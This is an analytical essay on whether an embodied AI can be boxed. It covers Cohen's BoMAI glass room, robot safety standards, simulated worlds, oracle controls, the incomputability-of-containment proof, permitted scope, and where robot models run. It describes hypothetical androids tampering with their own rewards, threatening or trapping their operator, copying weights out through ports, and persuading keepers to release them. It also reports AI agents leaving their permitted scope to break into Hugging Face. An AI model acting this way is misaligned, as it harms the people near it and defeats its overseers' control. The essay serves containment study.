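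Keeping the room sealed is harder, because the bound on vibrations relied on the weakness of a human body. A person working steadily at 100 watts delivers 360,000 joules in an hour. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a plausible size for an android, stores 7.2 million joules, twenty times as much. Motors can also vibrate faster than muscles, so the engineers would have to damp a wider range of frequencies. The glass would have to withstand a deliberate blow from a metal arm. These look like engineering problems, and thicker glass and more noise might solve them.

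A more serious difficulty is that the operator would share the glass box with the android. He enters rewards by blocking laser beams, and the android could block them too, giving itself a reward of 1 at every step. If the model ran on a computer inside the android, as in Case A, the android could also reach the stored rewards with its hands.

The glass box also has the exit beam. If the operator leaves with 40 steps remaining, the android could lose up to 40 units of reward, so the rule that makes the outside world worthless to the AI also gives it a motive to hold him captive until the time limit. The text version has the same motive, but it can only talk to him, while the android can stand in his way.

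Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail by the text version of BoMAI, which might threaten some disaster outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They answer that it could carry out the threat only through the operator's actions after he left, so he could prevent the disaster by going home and doing nothing. That is a good answer for an AI that can only display text, but an android can threaten to break the operator's arm and do it itself. It could also threaten to smash the glass and set off the explosives. The AI would lose its remaining reward if it did, so it might be bluffing, but the operator could die if he assumed so and was wrong.

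Cohen and colleagues describe any power that BoMAI would seek as limited to the inside of the box. This is reassuring when BoMAI acts only through a text screen. If it has an android body, however, the inside of the box includes a person within arm's reach who hands out the reward. The room no longer protects that person, though it may still protect everyone outside.

The keepers could make the box safer by adding a second pane of glass within the outer walls, with the operator and his laser beams on one side and the android on the other. The android could still frighten or charm him, but it could not grab him or enter its own rewards. However, it also could not do any work that involves touching people.

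### The cell around an industrial robot

Factories already separate people from strong machines in a similar way. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, took nearly eight years to revise, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 of the standard (International Organization for Standardization, 2025) treats the robot on its own as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the robot cell, which includes the robot, its tools, its surroundings and whatever protects people from it. As with Lampson's confined program, inspecting the robot alone is not enough to determine whether the whole arrangement is safe.

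*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the American workplace-safety regulator OSHA, distinguishes several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everywhere its moving parts could reach. The restricted space is what remains once mechanical stops or other limits are in place, and the operating space is the part the robot's program actually uses. The safeguarded space is the area protected by a fence or sensors. Engineers can measure all of these with a tape for an arm bolted to the floor, but the maximum space of a walking android depends on how far it can go on its battery and which doors it can get through.

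Occupational Health & Safety (2018), a trade magazine, reported that the most common safeguard was a fence with an interlocked gate, which stops the robot when someone opens it. The magazine recommends that the interlock cut the main power to the motors. The gate resembles the door that ends BoMAI's episode, but that door works by removing the AI's incentive to act, so it affects only an AI that has learned the rule. Cutting the power stops the robot whatever its program is computing. It would be sensible to add such a gate to the glass partition in the android's room.

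A robot cell is still a poor guide to holding a general AI. ISO (2025) limits Part 2 to hazards that arise when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in ways the installer could reasonably foresee. OSHA likewise traces collisions to unexpected movements, broken components and unexpected program changes. Neither account covers a robot that studies the gate in order to defeat it. Part 2 also excludes service robots that the public can approach, household robots, and the hazards of mounting a robot on a mobile platform, so an android that walks among visitors would be outside its scope. The contents of Part 2 include a clause on preventing anyone from getting trapped in the safeguarded space, whereas BoMAI's operator deliberately has himself locked inside the equivalent space.

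Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a robot cell under the new standard may rely on scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one. It protects workers only if the robot's stop circuit works, so an android that had disabled its stop circuit could walk straight through.

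### A simulated world as the closed place

The place could also exist only inside a computer. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating the first human-level AIs in virtual worlds. He thought AIs with physical bodies were especially risky because they could harm people directly and might compete with them for space and energy. An AI in a virtual world could do as it liked there while people studied it, and its designers could choose the laws of that world so that no action within it would let the AI out.

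Chalmers describes two ways to build a simulated world for an AI. The designers could simulate everything in it, including the AI's brain, down to the physics. That would take enormous computing power, and the AI could find its own brain and try to improve it. Or they could run the AI as a separate program that controls a body in a simpler world, as video games do. If the AI opened the head of its simulated body, it would find no brain there, and would have a harder time modifying itself. The second design therefore seems better for containing an AI.

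He did not expect either version to hold a superintelligence for good, because an AI that knows enough about people could act in ways that persuade anyone watching to release it. He therefore advised keeping facts about humans out of the virtual world and not talking to the AI at first, which he thought would at least make the early stages safer than building AIs with physical bodies. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers holds that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes unwatched and gather statistics at the end, and he thinks they may well find ways to stop such simulations from leaking. He also doubts Yampolskiy's view that keepers should never release a confined AI, even one they have reason to think benign. He argues that somebody will probably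 build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

Chalmers puts the observer outside the boundary, so every observation of the AI leaks information. Cohen puts the observer inside, so nothing leaks until he leaves, and by then the AI has nothing to gain from what he carries out. An advantage of Chalmers's virtual world is that nobody inside it can get hurt, unless the AI has companions there who can suffer. Keepers could easily combine the two ideas by putting the computer that runs the virtual world in Cohen's room and locking the researcher in with it.

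### Which of the four cases are closed

In Case A, the model, its weights and the body are all in one locked room, so the android is boxed if the walls and door can withstand it. A window onto the street makes no difference on this plain reading, but under the channel definition it means the android is not boxed. Cohen's stricter reading also rules out the window, and it requires that visitors stay until the episode ends and that the AI have no stake in what happens afterwards. An android with long-term aims would have good reason to influence what visitors do after they leave, so each visitor's departure would break its confinement.

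Case D is boxed if the isolated computer is in a closed room. A researcher who watches the simulated body on a monitor and then leaves takes what she has seen with her, so under Cohen's rule she would have to stay in the room until the run is over.

Case B is not boxed, because locking up the body leaves the model outside, in a data centre connected to the body by radio. An AI that controls its body remotely could still be boxed. In Cohen's design, the computer is in the wall rather than in the glass box, and if it controlled an android inside the glass box, both would be within one boundary.

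The android in Case C can walk out of any room, so it is not boxed either. Anyone who claims that an AI is in a closed place also has to say which people are in there with it, because the boundary can be drawn further out. One could consistently draw it around an island with no boats and call the android boxed. That might reassure people on the mainland, but it would not protect the islanders. By the same method, one could draw the boundary around the Earth and call every AI on it boxed.

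## The box as a limit on what the AI can do

Under a third definition of the box, an AI is boxed to the extent that it cannot act on the world. This definition would matter to the islanders, who would want to know what the android could do to them. A strict reading rules out working limbs altogether. Looser readings allow them as long as they cause no harm, or as long as the AI does only what its keepers have permitted.

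### Taking away the hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He classes boxing as a form of capability control, his term for methods that limit what an AI can do rather than shape what it wants. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises boxing in his sense as physical or informational containment that limits the AI's sensors and actuators. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists other kinds of capability control. Keepers can stunt an AI by making it less capable or giving it less information, and they can set tripwires that shut it down if it crosses a specified limit.

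According to a summary of Bostrom's account by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), physical containment means putting the AI in a container and letting it act only through selected actuators. The keepers remove robotic arms and anything else it could use to break out. They may also need a Faraday cage to block radio signals from the AI's own processor. Even arms inside the container are a problem, because the AI could use them to build something that gets through the wall. An android's body is the sort of equipment Bostrom wants kept out of the container.

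*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists the physical controls. The oracle sits in a Faraday cage that contains inert gas or a vacuum. It has no manipulators, and ideally little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it cannot manufacture things. The keepers could surround the cage with high explosives for a gatekeeper to set off, and bury the installation in a concrete bunker.

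Armstrong trusts "dumb" precautions more than clever ones. He writes that an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock using only a blinking light, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". An android has limbs, so its keepers would have to find out how much force it can exert and build walls that can withstand it.

He thinks keepers should always use the physical controls but not rely on them, because the oracle's answers still reach people. It could persuade someone to release it, hide a trap in a technology it designs, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. He therefore also proposes limiting the answers, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and resetting the oracle after each run to disrupt long-term plans.

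He also suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random sample of the answers. If 0.3% of the answers were false, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample is therefore good evidence that false answers are rare, although a single one could still do great harm. The method suits an android less well, because keepers can hold back an oracle's answers until they have checked them, but can review an android's movements only after they have happened.

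Still, in a footnote replying to people who think an AI must have a body, Armstrong says that an embodied AI could stay inside a particular box and interact with the outside world only through questions. The android in Case A would be an oracle of this kind if people outside the room only passed it questions and read its answers.

### An arm bolted to a bench

On the strict reading, the android in Case A is not boxed even then, because it can still move things. No working android is boxed on this reading, whether or not the door is locked.

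The strict reading, on which an AI is out of its box if it acts on the world, seems wrong for simpler machines. Suppose an AI controls a robot arm that is bolted to a bench in a locked laboratory and can reach 80 centimetres. The arm spends the night stacking wooden blocks. The AI is out of its box on the strict reading, although it has moved nothing except the blocks.

If having actuators took an AI out of its box, an oracle would be out of its box too, because screens and loudspeakers are actuators. The LessWrong post *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* uses "output boxing" to mean limits on both physical action and communication. Limiting both makes sense, but an AI allowed no output of either kind would be useless.

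A more sensible question is how much the AI can bring about. *Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats an agent's options as depending on both its environment and its capabilities. The same robot arm may be able to undo its own bolts if its keepers leave a spanner on the bench, and can send email if they leave a keyboard connected to the internet. The arm can also affect things beyond its reach. If it throws a screwdriver at 5 metres per second from a metre above the floor, the screwdriver can land more than 3 metres away.

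People can also box an AI by limiting its abilities. Musk's plan for a robot that people can outrun counts as partial boxing here because it makes the robot less able to hurt anyone, though it does little to control information. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* proposes limiting what a service robot knows instead. A separate system would censor what the robot sees and hears so that it never learns about weapons, chip design or programming languages. As a last resort, that system could slow or freeze the robot's movements. Another participant objects that a ban on programming may be impossible, because analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence. In any case, the censorship would come too late for a model that had already learned about these subjects from human writing.

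With partial boxing, however, keepers have no obvious scale for comparing two machines. A strong arm on a bench can do things a weak android cannot, but the android can walk. To say which is more tightly boxed, someone has to decide which outcomes matter, and harm to people is the natural place to start.

### Containment as the absence of harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the outside world when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They argue that no program can carry out such a strategy in general.

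Let R be the machine's program and D its input, which may be as complicated as the state of the world. They split the task into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it would not. It must always give an answer in a finite time.
- Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm returns TRUE and runs it if Harm returns FALSE.

Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the proof concerns Harm. It relies on a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. No program can determine, for every program T and every input I, whether T will eventually halt on I or run forever.

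No such checker exists, because a programmer could use it to write a program that it gets wrong. This contrary program takes the text of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. If the checker's output is yes, the contrary program loops forever, and if the output is no, it halts. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when the checker predicts that it won't, so the checker is wrong about it.

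Alfonseca and colleagues then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes T and I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans, a program that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

Step 1 harms nobody, because T runs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that the proof treats as isolated from the outside world. Step 2 happens only if step 1 comes to an end. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I:

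Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I

With a working Harm function, anyone could tell whether any given program halts by checking whether the matching HaltHarm is harmful. No program can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, an android could be programmed to check whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and to hit the nearest person if it finds one that is not. To know whether it will ever hit anyone, its keepers would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

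Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable. In practice, they write, the machine's keepers could at best make their error rate as small as they like, but never zero.

### What the proof leaves open

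The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single checker works for every program, but a particular program may still be checkable. *On Controllability of AI* is pessimistic about advanced AI, yet it gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely from its source code. Similarly, an engineer could add a few lines to the bench arm's controller that block any command to bend the elbow past 90 degrees. She could then prove that the controller never sends such a command, without knowing how the AI chooses its movements.

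Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence could not be so restricted, because it would have to take in the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This argument is serious because even a single known program is unpredictable in general if it will run any program contained in its input. But keepers can choose to build something narrower. An android that folds laundry, for example, does not need to run every program it is shown.

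Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver, a very small program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting. No general method identifies busy beavers of every size, but people can settle the question one size at a time. When the paper appeared, the best known program with five internal states halted after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would halt. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, some six decades after mathematicians first posed the problem. Given how long that took, nobody should expect the same approach to work on a model with billions of weights.

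The theorem also applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which no android has. In principle, someone could run a finite machine in isolation until it either halts or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat forever. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A more useful way around the theorem is to let keepers block some harmless actions. The definition of "containable" requires the strategy to allow every harmless action. If keepers drop that requirement, they can block anything they cannot prove safe, and the theorem does not rule this out. They would switch off the android that is testing Goldbach's conjecture, perhaps needlessly, but it would not hit anyone. Blocking so much could make a general AI much less useful, because keepers might be unable to prove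 the safety of much of what it does.

The theorem also does not apply to a container that blocks every effect. The proof itself depends on such a container, since T can do anything in step 1 only because nothing gets out of the Turing machine. Similarly, the keepers in Case D have to know that the computer is isolated, but they do not have to predict what their AI will do with its simulated fists. Whether the computer is isolated depends on cables, walls and people, not on the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation gives up the benefits of the AI. This is a good objection to using such a box, but it does not show that one is impossible.

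Even a perfect Harm function would not show whether an AI is boxed in the ordinary sense, which is a separate problem with the harm reading. An android that wandered a city for a year without hurting anyone would count as contained, while an oracle in a bunker would not if one of its correct answers helped a poisoner. Alfonseca and colleagues also leave "harmful to humans" undefined, so someone would have to decide whether an android does harm when it steps on a person's toe or frightens a child.

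### Permitted scope

Keepers who cannot predict harm can still write down what the AI may do. Under the computer security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. For example, a program that prints payslips can read the salary file but not change it, so an intruder who takes over the program cannot use it to raise his own salary. An AI is boxed under this definition if something holds it to its permitted scope, the list of actions and resources its keepers have authorised.

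Babcock states the same idea in slides hosted by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute): "A container's job is to enforce policy". A policy for a robot could specify rooms, objects, speeds and times of day. In Yampolskiy's definition, an authority approves exchanges of information. Such a policy extends that definition to physical acts.

Makers of self-driving cars already set limits like these for machines that move among people. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Fog can put the car outside its domain even if the car's behavior hasn't changed, so the car needs a way to stop safely or hand over to a driver.

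Suppose a hospital permits an android to take clean linen from the laundry to Ward 3 between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. At 5.50 p.m. the android turns the handle of the laundry door, which is within its scope. A minute later it uses the same wrist movement to turn the handle of the medicine cupboard, which is outside its scope. When it goes back to pushing its trolley along the service corridor, it is within its scope again. If it is still pushing the trolley at 6.01 p.m., it is outside its scope because the permitted hours have ended.

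Unlike the strict reading, this definition distinguishes the linen from the medicine. It also avoids the difficulty in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. Their Harm function has to predict everything that will follow from running the program, but a mechanism that checks each movement against a list has to classify only the next movement.

A list of what an AI may do doesn't physically stop it from doing anything else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their permitted scope and broke into Hugging Face. If the medicine cupboard is unlocked and the android leaves it alone, the android is obedient but not boxed. To box it, the hospital could lock the cupboard, or put a controller between the AI and the motors that blocks the hand from moving towards the cupboard.

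Writing the list is also hard. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a rule that the AI should use only specific resources, but adds "if we can define those". Armstrong finds it easier to define the box than to define staying in it. For example, the definition would have to let an oracle's waste heat leave the box but forbid a laser beam, though both are energy. An android's keepers would want to let it lean on a wall but not push the wall over.

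Permissions can also combine to allow more than anyone intended. If the hospital android may carry sacks of linen and may open the fire exit when the alarm sounds, it could set off the alarm and carry a sack of medicine out of the building. It could also do harm within its scope, such as by running a loaded trolley over somebody's foot. How much protection the scope gives depends on how well the keepers chose the permissions and on what enforces them.

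### Verdicts on Cases A to D

| Case | Boxed if it cannot act | Boxed if no harm follows | Boxed if something holds it to its permitted scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: on board, no radio, locked room | No, because it can move its limbs | Yes while it is alone and the room holds; uncertain once a visitor enters | Yes for the rule against leaving, which the lock enforces; other rules need their own enforcement |
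| B: data centre, radio-controlled body | No, because it can move the body's limbs | Uncertain, because nobody has specified who is near the body or what else the model can reach | Not as it stands, though keepers could check each command on the radio link |
| C: on board, no radio, free to walk | No | Nobody could establish this without predicting what it will do among strangers | No, because nothing enforces any limit |
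| D: simulated body, isolated computer | Yes, if the simulated limbs are its only actuators | Yes, while the isolation holds | Yes, if the simulator and the isolation both hold |

The android in Case C has permission to go anywhere and meet anyone, so it is within its scope when it walks into a shop. But if its keepers have also forbidden it to take things, nothing in the shop enforces the ban, and the shopkeeper's only protection is the android's willingness to obey.

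In Case D, the AI might find a bug in the simulator and run its own code on the host computer, as Babcock and colleagues imagine with the Mario player. If that computer is still isolated, the AI has moved nothing outside and harmed nobody, so it is still boxed by the first two standards. But it has left its permitted scope, and its keepers would want to know that before connecting the computer to anything else.

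## Where the AI is when it controls a body

A visitor could not tell the androids in Case A and Case B apart. Both might turn to face her and open a door. But in Case B the model that chooses these movements runs in a data centre, so the AI is not in the android, and locking the android up confines its cameras and motors but not the AI. Companies already make robots of both kinds, as well as robots that split the computation between an onboard computer and a distant one.

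### What runs on the robot

Most of these robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind model whose large part ran in Google's data centres and whose small part, the action decoder, ran on the robot's own computer. The large part responded in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole process, from camera image to movement, took about 250 milliseconds. Waiting for a new response before every movement would make the robot jerky, so each response covered a short run of movements, which the robot made at 50 a second. If the connection to the data centre dropped, the robot could presumably finish its current run but would then get no further guidance from the large part.

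Three months later Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a model that runs entirely on the robot, for places with a poor connection or none. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the three models in the family as of July 2026. The main action model can control a whole humanoid. A reasoning model plans tasks that last several minutes, talks to people and directs the action model. The third, On-Device 2, moves a robot without any network, but running locally makes it less capable. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it is limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. TheSecond limit applies to androids, which have many joints.

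Google DeepMind recommends pairing the local model with a reasoning model that can assess whether an action is safe. Parada reports that the newest reasoning model can detect a person coming too close and stop the robot. Google offers that model through its online services. If the connection dropped, a robot using it over the internet would lose this check, but the local model could keep moving the arms. Cutting the radio, the obvious first step in boxing a robot, may therefore disable one of its safeguards.

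Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, runs the two models in its *Helix* system on separate processors inside the robot. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. The smaller, with 80 million weights, sends out movement commands 200 times a second. The robot needs no outside connection to act, so cutting one would not stop it.

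In less than a year, the company 1X has used several arrangements for where to run the AI that controls its home robot, NEO. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes Redwood, a model with 160 million weights that runs on the robot about five times a second, so that NEO can work in places with a poor connection, such as a basement or a campsite. A language model on another computer interprets the owner's speech and converts each request into a list of numbers for Redwood. Without a connection to that computer, NEO could continue a task but could not understand a new spoken request.

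In January 2026, 1X showed a much larger model controlling the same body from a server (1X, 2026). The model generates a video of NEO doing the task, and a second program works out which movements would produce that video. The server needed 11 seconds on several processors to generate 5 seconds of video, and another second to extract the movements. If the link failed, NEO would have no movements to carry out beyond those it had already received. In March, 1X's *Developing NEO's AI Using NVIDIA's Robotics Platform* (2026) emphasised running the company's models on board. An April press release (1X, 2026) promised that each NEO from the company's new factory would do its perception, reasoning and safety-critical computing on the robot. These are a manufacturer's statements about its own product, and they do not rule out a connection for other purposes.

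Sometimes the remote controller is a person. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, on the Czech technology site smartmania.cz, reports that NEO's owner can book a 1X employee to guide the robot through an unfamiliar job using a virtual-reality headset. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that a person controlled NEO throughout the Wall Street Journal's test in October 2025. It also mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera that December after its remote operator apparently disconnected. Cutting the link to stop a two-legged robot might therefore make it fall on somebody.

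### Storing a model and running one

A radio link good enough for camera images and motor commands may also be good enough for the weights. If each weight takes up one byte (eight bits), a model with 7 billion weights is 7 gigabytes. Over a link of 100 megabits a second it takes

7 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10⁸ = 560 seconds

or a little over nine minutes. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes.

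| Model | Weights | Size at one byte per weight | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, on board NEO | 160 million | 0.16 GB | 13 seconds |
| The larger part of Helix | 7 billion | 7 GB | 9 minutes |
| 1X's video model, on a server | 14 billion | 14 GB | 19 minutes |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 22 hours |

Developers often store weights at two bytes each, which doubles the transfer times, or at half a byte, which halves them. A transfer that took 22 hours would give keepers some chance of noticing it. But a data centre may have a link of 10 gigabits a second, which would transfer even the largest model in the table in about 13 minutes.

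Running that model is much harder than storing it. The weights have to be in fast memory because the computer uses many or all of them every time the model chooses a word or a movement. The 7-billion-weight part of Helix runs 8 times a second, so it would have to read about 56 gigabytes a second if it used every weight once each time. At the same rate, a trillion-weight model would have to read 8,000 gigabytes a second. Some large models read less because they use only a fraction of their weights at each step, but the rest still have to be quickly accessible.

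A robot has little room for such hardware. The Jetson AGX Thor, a computer that NVIDIA sells for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to The Robot Report. It could easily hold a model of Helix's size. A trillion weights at one byte each would fill almost all the memory of eight Thors, which together could draw 1,040 watts. NEO's battery stores 0.75 kilowatt-hours, according to SlashGear, so eight Thors at full power would empty it in about 43 minutes, even if NEO's motors used no power.

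*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) treats remote computing as a way to use larger models, but also describes its drawbacks. Messages can arrive late, irregularly or not at all. Even when a reply arrives, it is based on the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. If someone has stepped forward since then, the robot may swing its arm into them.

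Delay also limits how far away the computer can be. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) gives the example of a pair of robot arms whose model runs in the cloud because it is too large and slow for the onboard hardware. The arms need a new command every 100 milliseconds. The model takes up to 80 milliseconds and handling the images can take another 3, which leaves 17 for the round trip over the network. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the data centre can be at most 1,700 kilometres away, and in practice must be nearer. A model that only plans the next few minutes and leaves quick movements to a program on the robot could be on another continent.

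For now, the most capable models, which people have the most reason to box, are also the least likely to fit inside an android. Keepers should not count on this lasting, since better hardware and more efficient models could change it within a few years.

### What capturing the body achieves

In Case A, keepers who destroy the android stop the AI running inside it and erase whatever it had learned since someone last saved a copy. But the model still exists if the developers kept the weights elsewhere, as they almost certainly did, because they would have trained it on other computers first. Figure ran a single set of Helix weights on two robots at once while they put away groceries. If somebody had crushed one robot, the other would still have had the whole model.

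Capturing the android intact is useful to a thief as well as to the keepers. Anyone who steals it in Case A also gets the AI's weights and, unless the keepers encrypted them, can run them on another computer without the original restrictions.

In Case B, the AI would survive the destruction of the android and might find another body, even one of a different make. Parada reports that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new kind of two-armed robot with a few hours of training, typically on fewer than 200 examples. To stop the AI itself, the keepers have to go to the data centre. To stop only the body, they can cut the link from a distance, provided they know what any small model on board will do without the link. A thief who took the android would get any small model on board and perhaps the passwords for the link, but not the main weights.

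In Case C, the android carries its weights with it, so the keepers have to find it and then establish where it has been. It has no radio, but if its computer has a port within reach of its hands, it could plug itself into a stranger's laptop. At 100 megabits a second, copying 7 billion weights would take nine minutes, and many cables are faster. Recovering the android would therefore not prove that there were no other copies. The same could happen in Case A if a visitor brought a laptop into the room, so the keepers there would want to seal the ports.

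Removing an AI's body can achieve very little if its computer stays connected. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a video of a defective NEO head that someone at 1X had put on a shelf. When asked to choose a film, the head turned on the television and started *The Lord of the Rings*. It had no arms to pick up a remote control, but it still had cameras, microphones, speakers and an internet connection.

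### Where the agent ends

Researchers in reinforcement learning also draw a line between an AI and the rest of the world, though they are not trying to confine anything. They divide a problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto usually place a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, and they treat an animal's muscles and skeleton the same way. Their general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. By this rule, a program controlling a robot ends at the commands it sends. It can send any command to the elbow motor, but it cannot decide where the elbow ends up, because the motor may be too weak or a table may be in the way.

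Sutton and Barto adopted this line between agent and environment to state learning problems clearly, and keepers would be misusing it if they treated it as the wall of the box. No working android could ever be inside, because every motor command and camera image crosses the line, whether the android is locked in a room or out in the street. By Sutton and Barto's rule, rewards come from outside the agent even if the computer that runs the agent also calculates them, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no reason to learn the task. But the agent may still be able to reach rewards that are outside it, as the android in Cohen's glass room illustrates.

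The convention is more useful for deciding where to put a check. Every command from the program to the motors crosses this line, so a controller placed there can examine each one before anything moves, like the mediator on the radio link in Case B.

Sutton and Barto also allow several agents in one robot, each with its own boundary. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that would fit this. One program interprets the scene and sets goals, another turns the goals into joint positions 200 times a second, and a third keeps the robot balanced by commanding the joints 1,000 times a second. For the program that sets the goals, the other two are part of the environment. Anyone who wants to box "the AI" in such a robot has to say which program they mean. If a company moved only the goal-setting program to a data centre, the AI would be only partly in the robot.

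### A brain in Houston and a body in Tulsa

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined something close to Case B in his 1978 essay *Where Am I?* In the story, surgeons in Houston remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat, connected by radio to the nerves of his body. This lets the body go underground near Tulsa to recover a warhead whose radiation harms only brain tissue. Before he leaves, Dennett visits his brain and tries to think of himself as being in the vat. He fails, because it seems to him that he is standing outside it and looking in. Later, while his body is under Tulsa, the radio links fail one by one. Once the last one is gone, it seems to him that he is in Houston without a body, although neither his brain nor his body has moved.

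Dennett also wonders what would happen if he committed a robbery in California while his brain was in Texas. California could jail the body and leave the brain comfortable in its vat. Texas could lock up the brain while the body took a boat to Rio, and Dennett writes that he would then consider himself a free man. This is a good argument against boxing an AI by guarding only the data centre. The keepers in Case B may know which building the model is in and have every door locked while the android walks around somewhere else. Confining only the android leaves the model free to use its other connections, so keepers have to control the model, the body and the link between them.

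An AI in Case B might make the same mistake about its location that Dennett found natural. If someone asked where it was, it could sincerely name the room its cameras showed, so its answer would be poor evidence of where it was running.

Late in the story, Dennett learns that technicians have built a computer duplicate of his brain and kept it synchronised with the original. A switch determines which of them controls his body, and he feels no difference when somebody flips it. People watching an android have a similar problem, because they may not be able to tell from its movements whether a model on board, a model elsewhere or a person in a headset is controlling it. The robot NEO has lights in place of ears, which change colour while a 1X employee is in control, according to smartmania.cz. A similar signal would be useful on a confined android too, as long as the AI couldn't control the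 lights.

Dennett's story leaves open where he is, and keepers don't need to decide where an AI "really" is. They can find out which computers store its weights, which computers are running it and which machines it controls, and they can list all of these in a boundary specification.

### Hardware that cannot be copied

A body would confine an AI much more tightly if the AI could not run anywhere else. In a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described hardware that would have this effect. Manufacturers make digital computers so precisely that the same program gives the same results on any of them, but this precision takes energy and money. Hinton suggested that they could instead use cheap analogue hardware whose parts vary in unknown ways. Each machine would learn settings suited to its own quirks, and those settings would be of little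 use in any other machine. Hinton called this mortal computation, because what a machine has learned is lost when its hardware dies.

The idea should interest robot makers, since Hinton thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. An android with such hardware could carry a model that would otherwise need a rack of processors. Its keepers could also confine the AI much as they would a person, because it would have no usable weights to send out or leave with the developers, and whoever captured the body would have the only instance. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* claims that an AI in a factory robot is tied to that machine, and with this hardware the claim would be true.

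Any suitable computer can run a copy of a present digital model's weights, so the model is not tied to one body. 1X trains NEO's models on cloud processors before loading them onto the robots. Makers benefit commercially from this, because they can correct a fault once and send the new weights to every robot they have sold. Keepers could imitate mortal computation, in which a model runs only on its original hardware, by encrypting an android's weights with a key that only its own processor holds. That would hinder a thief who copied the files, but it would not protect the developers' original copy, and it would stop working if anyone extracted the key.

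Mortal hardware would not prevent every kind of escape either. Hinton discusses passing on such a machine's knowledge through distillation, in which a second network learns to give the same answers as the first. An android that could talk freely with an outside computer might teach it a great deal this way without sending any weights, though the process could be slow and the copy imperfect. The hardware also would not restrict what the android did with its body. In Case C, its keepers would have only one machine to look for, but it could go anywhere until they found it.

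## What a body adds to the danger and what it takes away

While the android in Case C is at large, it can break a window or carry off a hard disk, which a program without a body can't do directly. People disagree about how much this adds to the danger. An AI clever enough to need a box might get people or machines to do such things for it, and a robot is slow and easy to spot.

### A fast mind confined to a house

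The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early argument that an AI could escape without a body. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he answers the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asks his readers to imagine being unable to leave their house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the readers could, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

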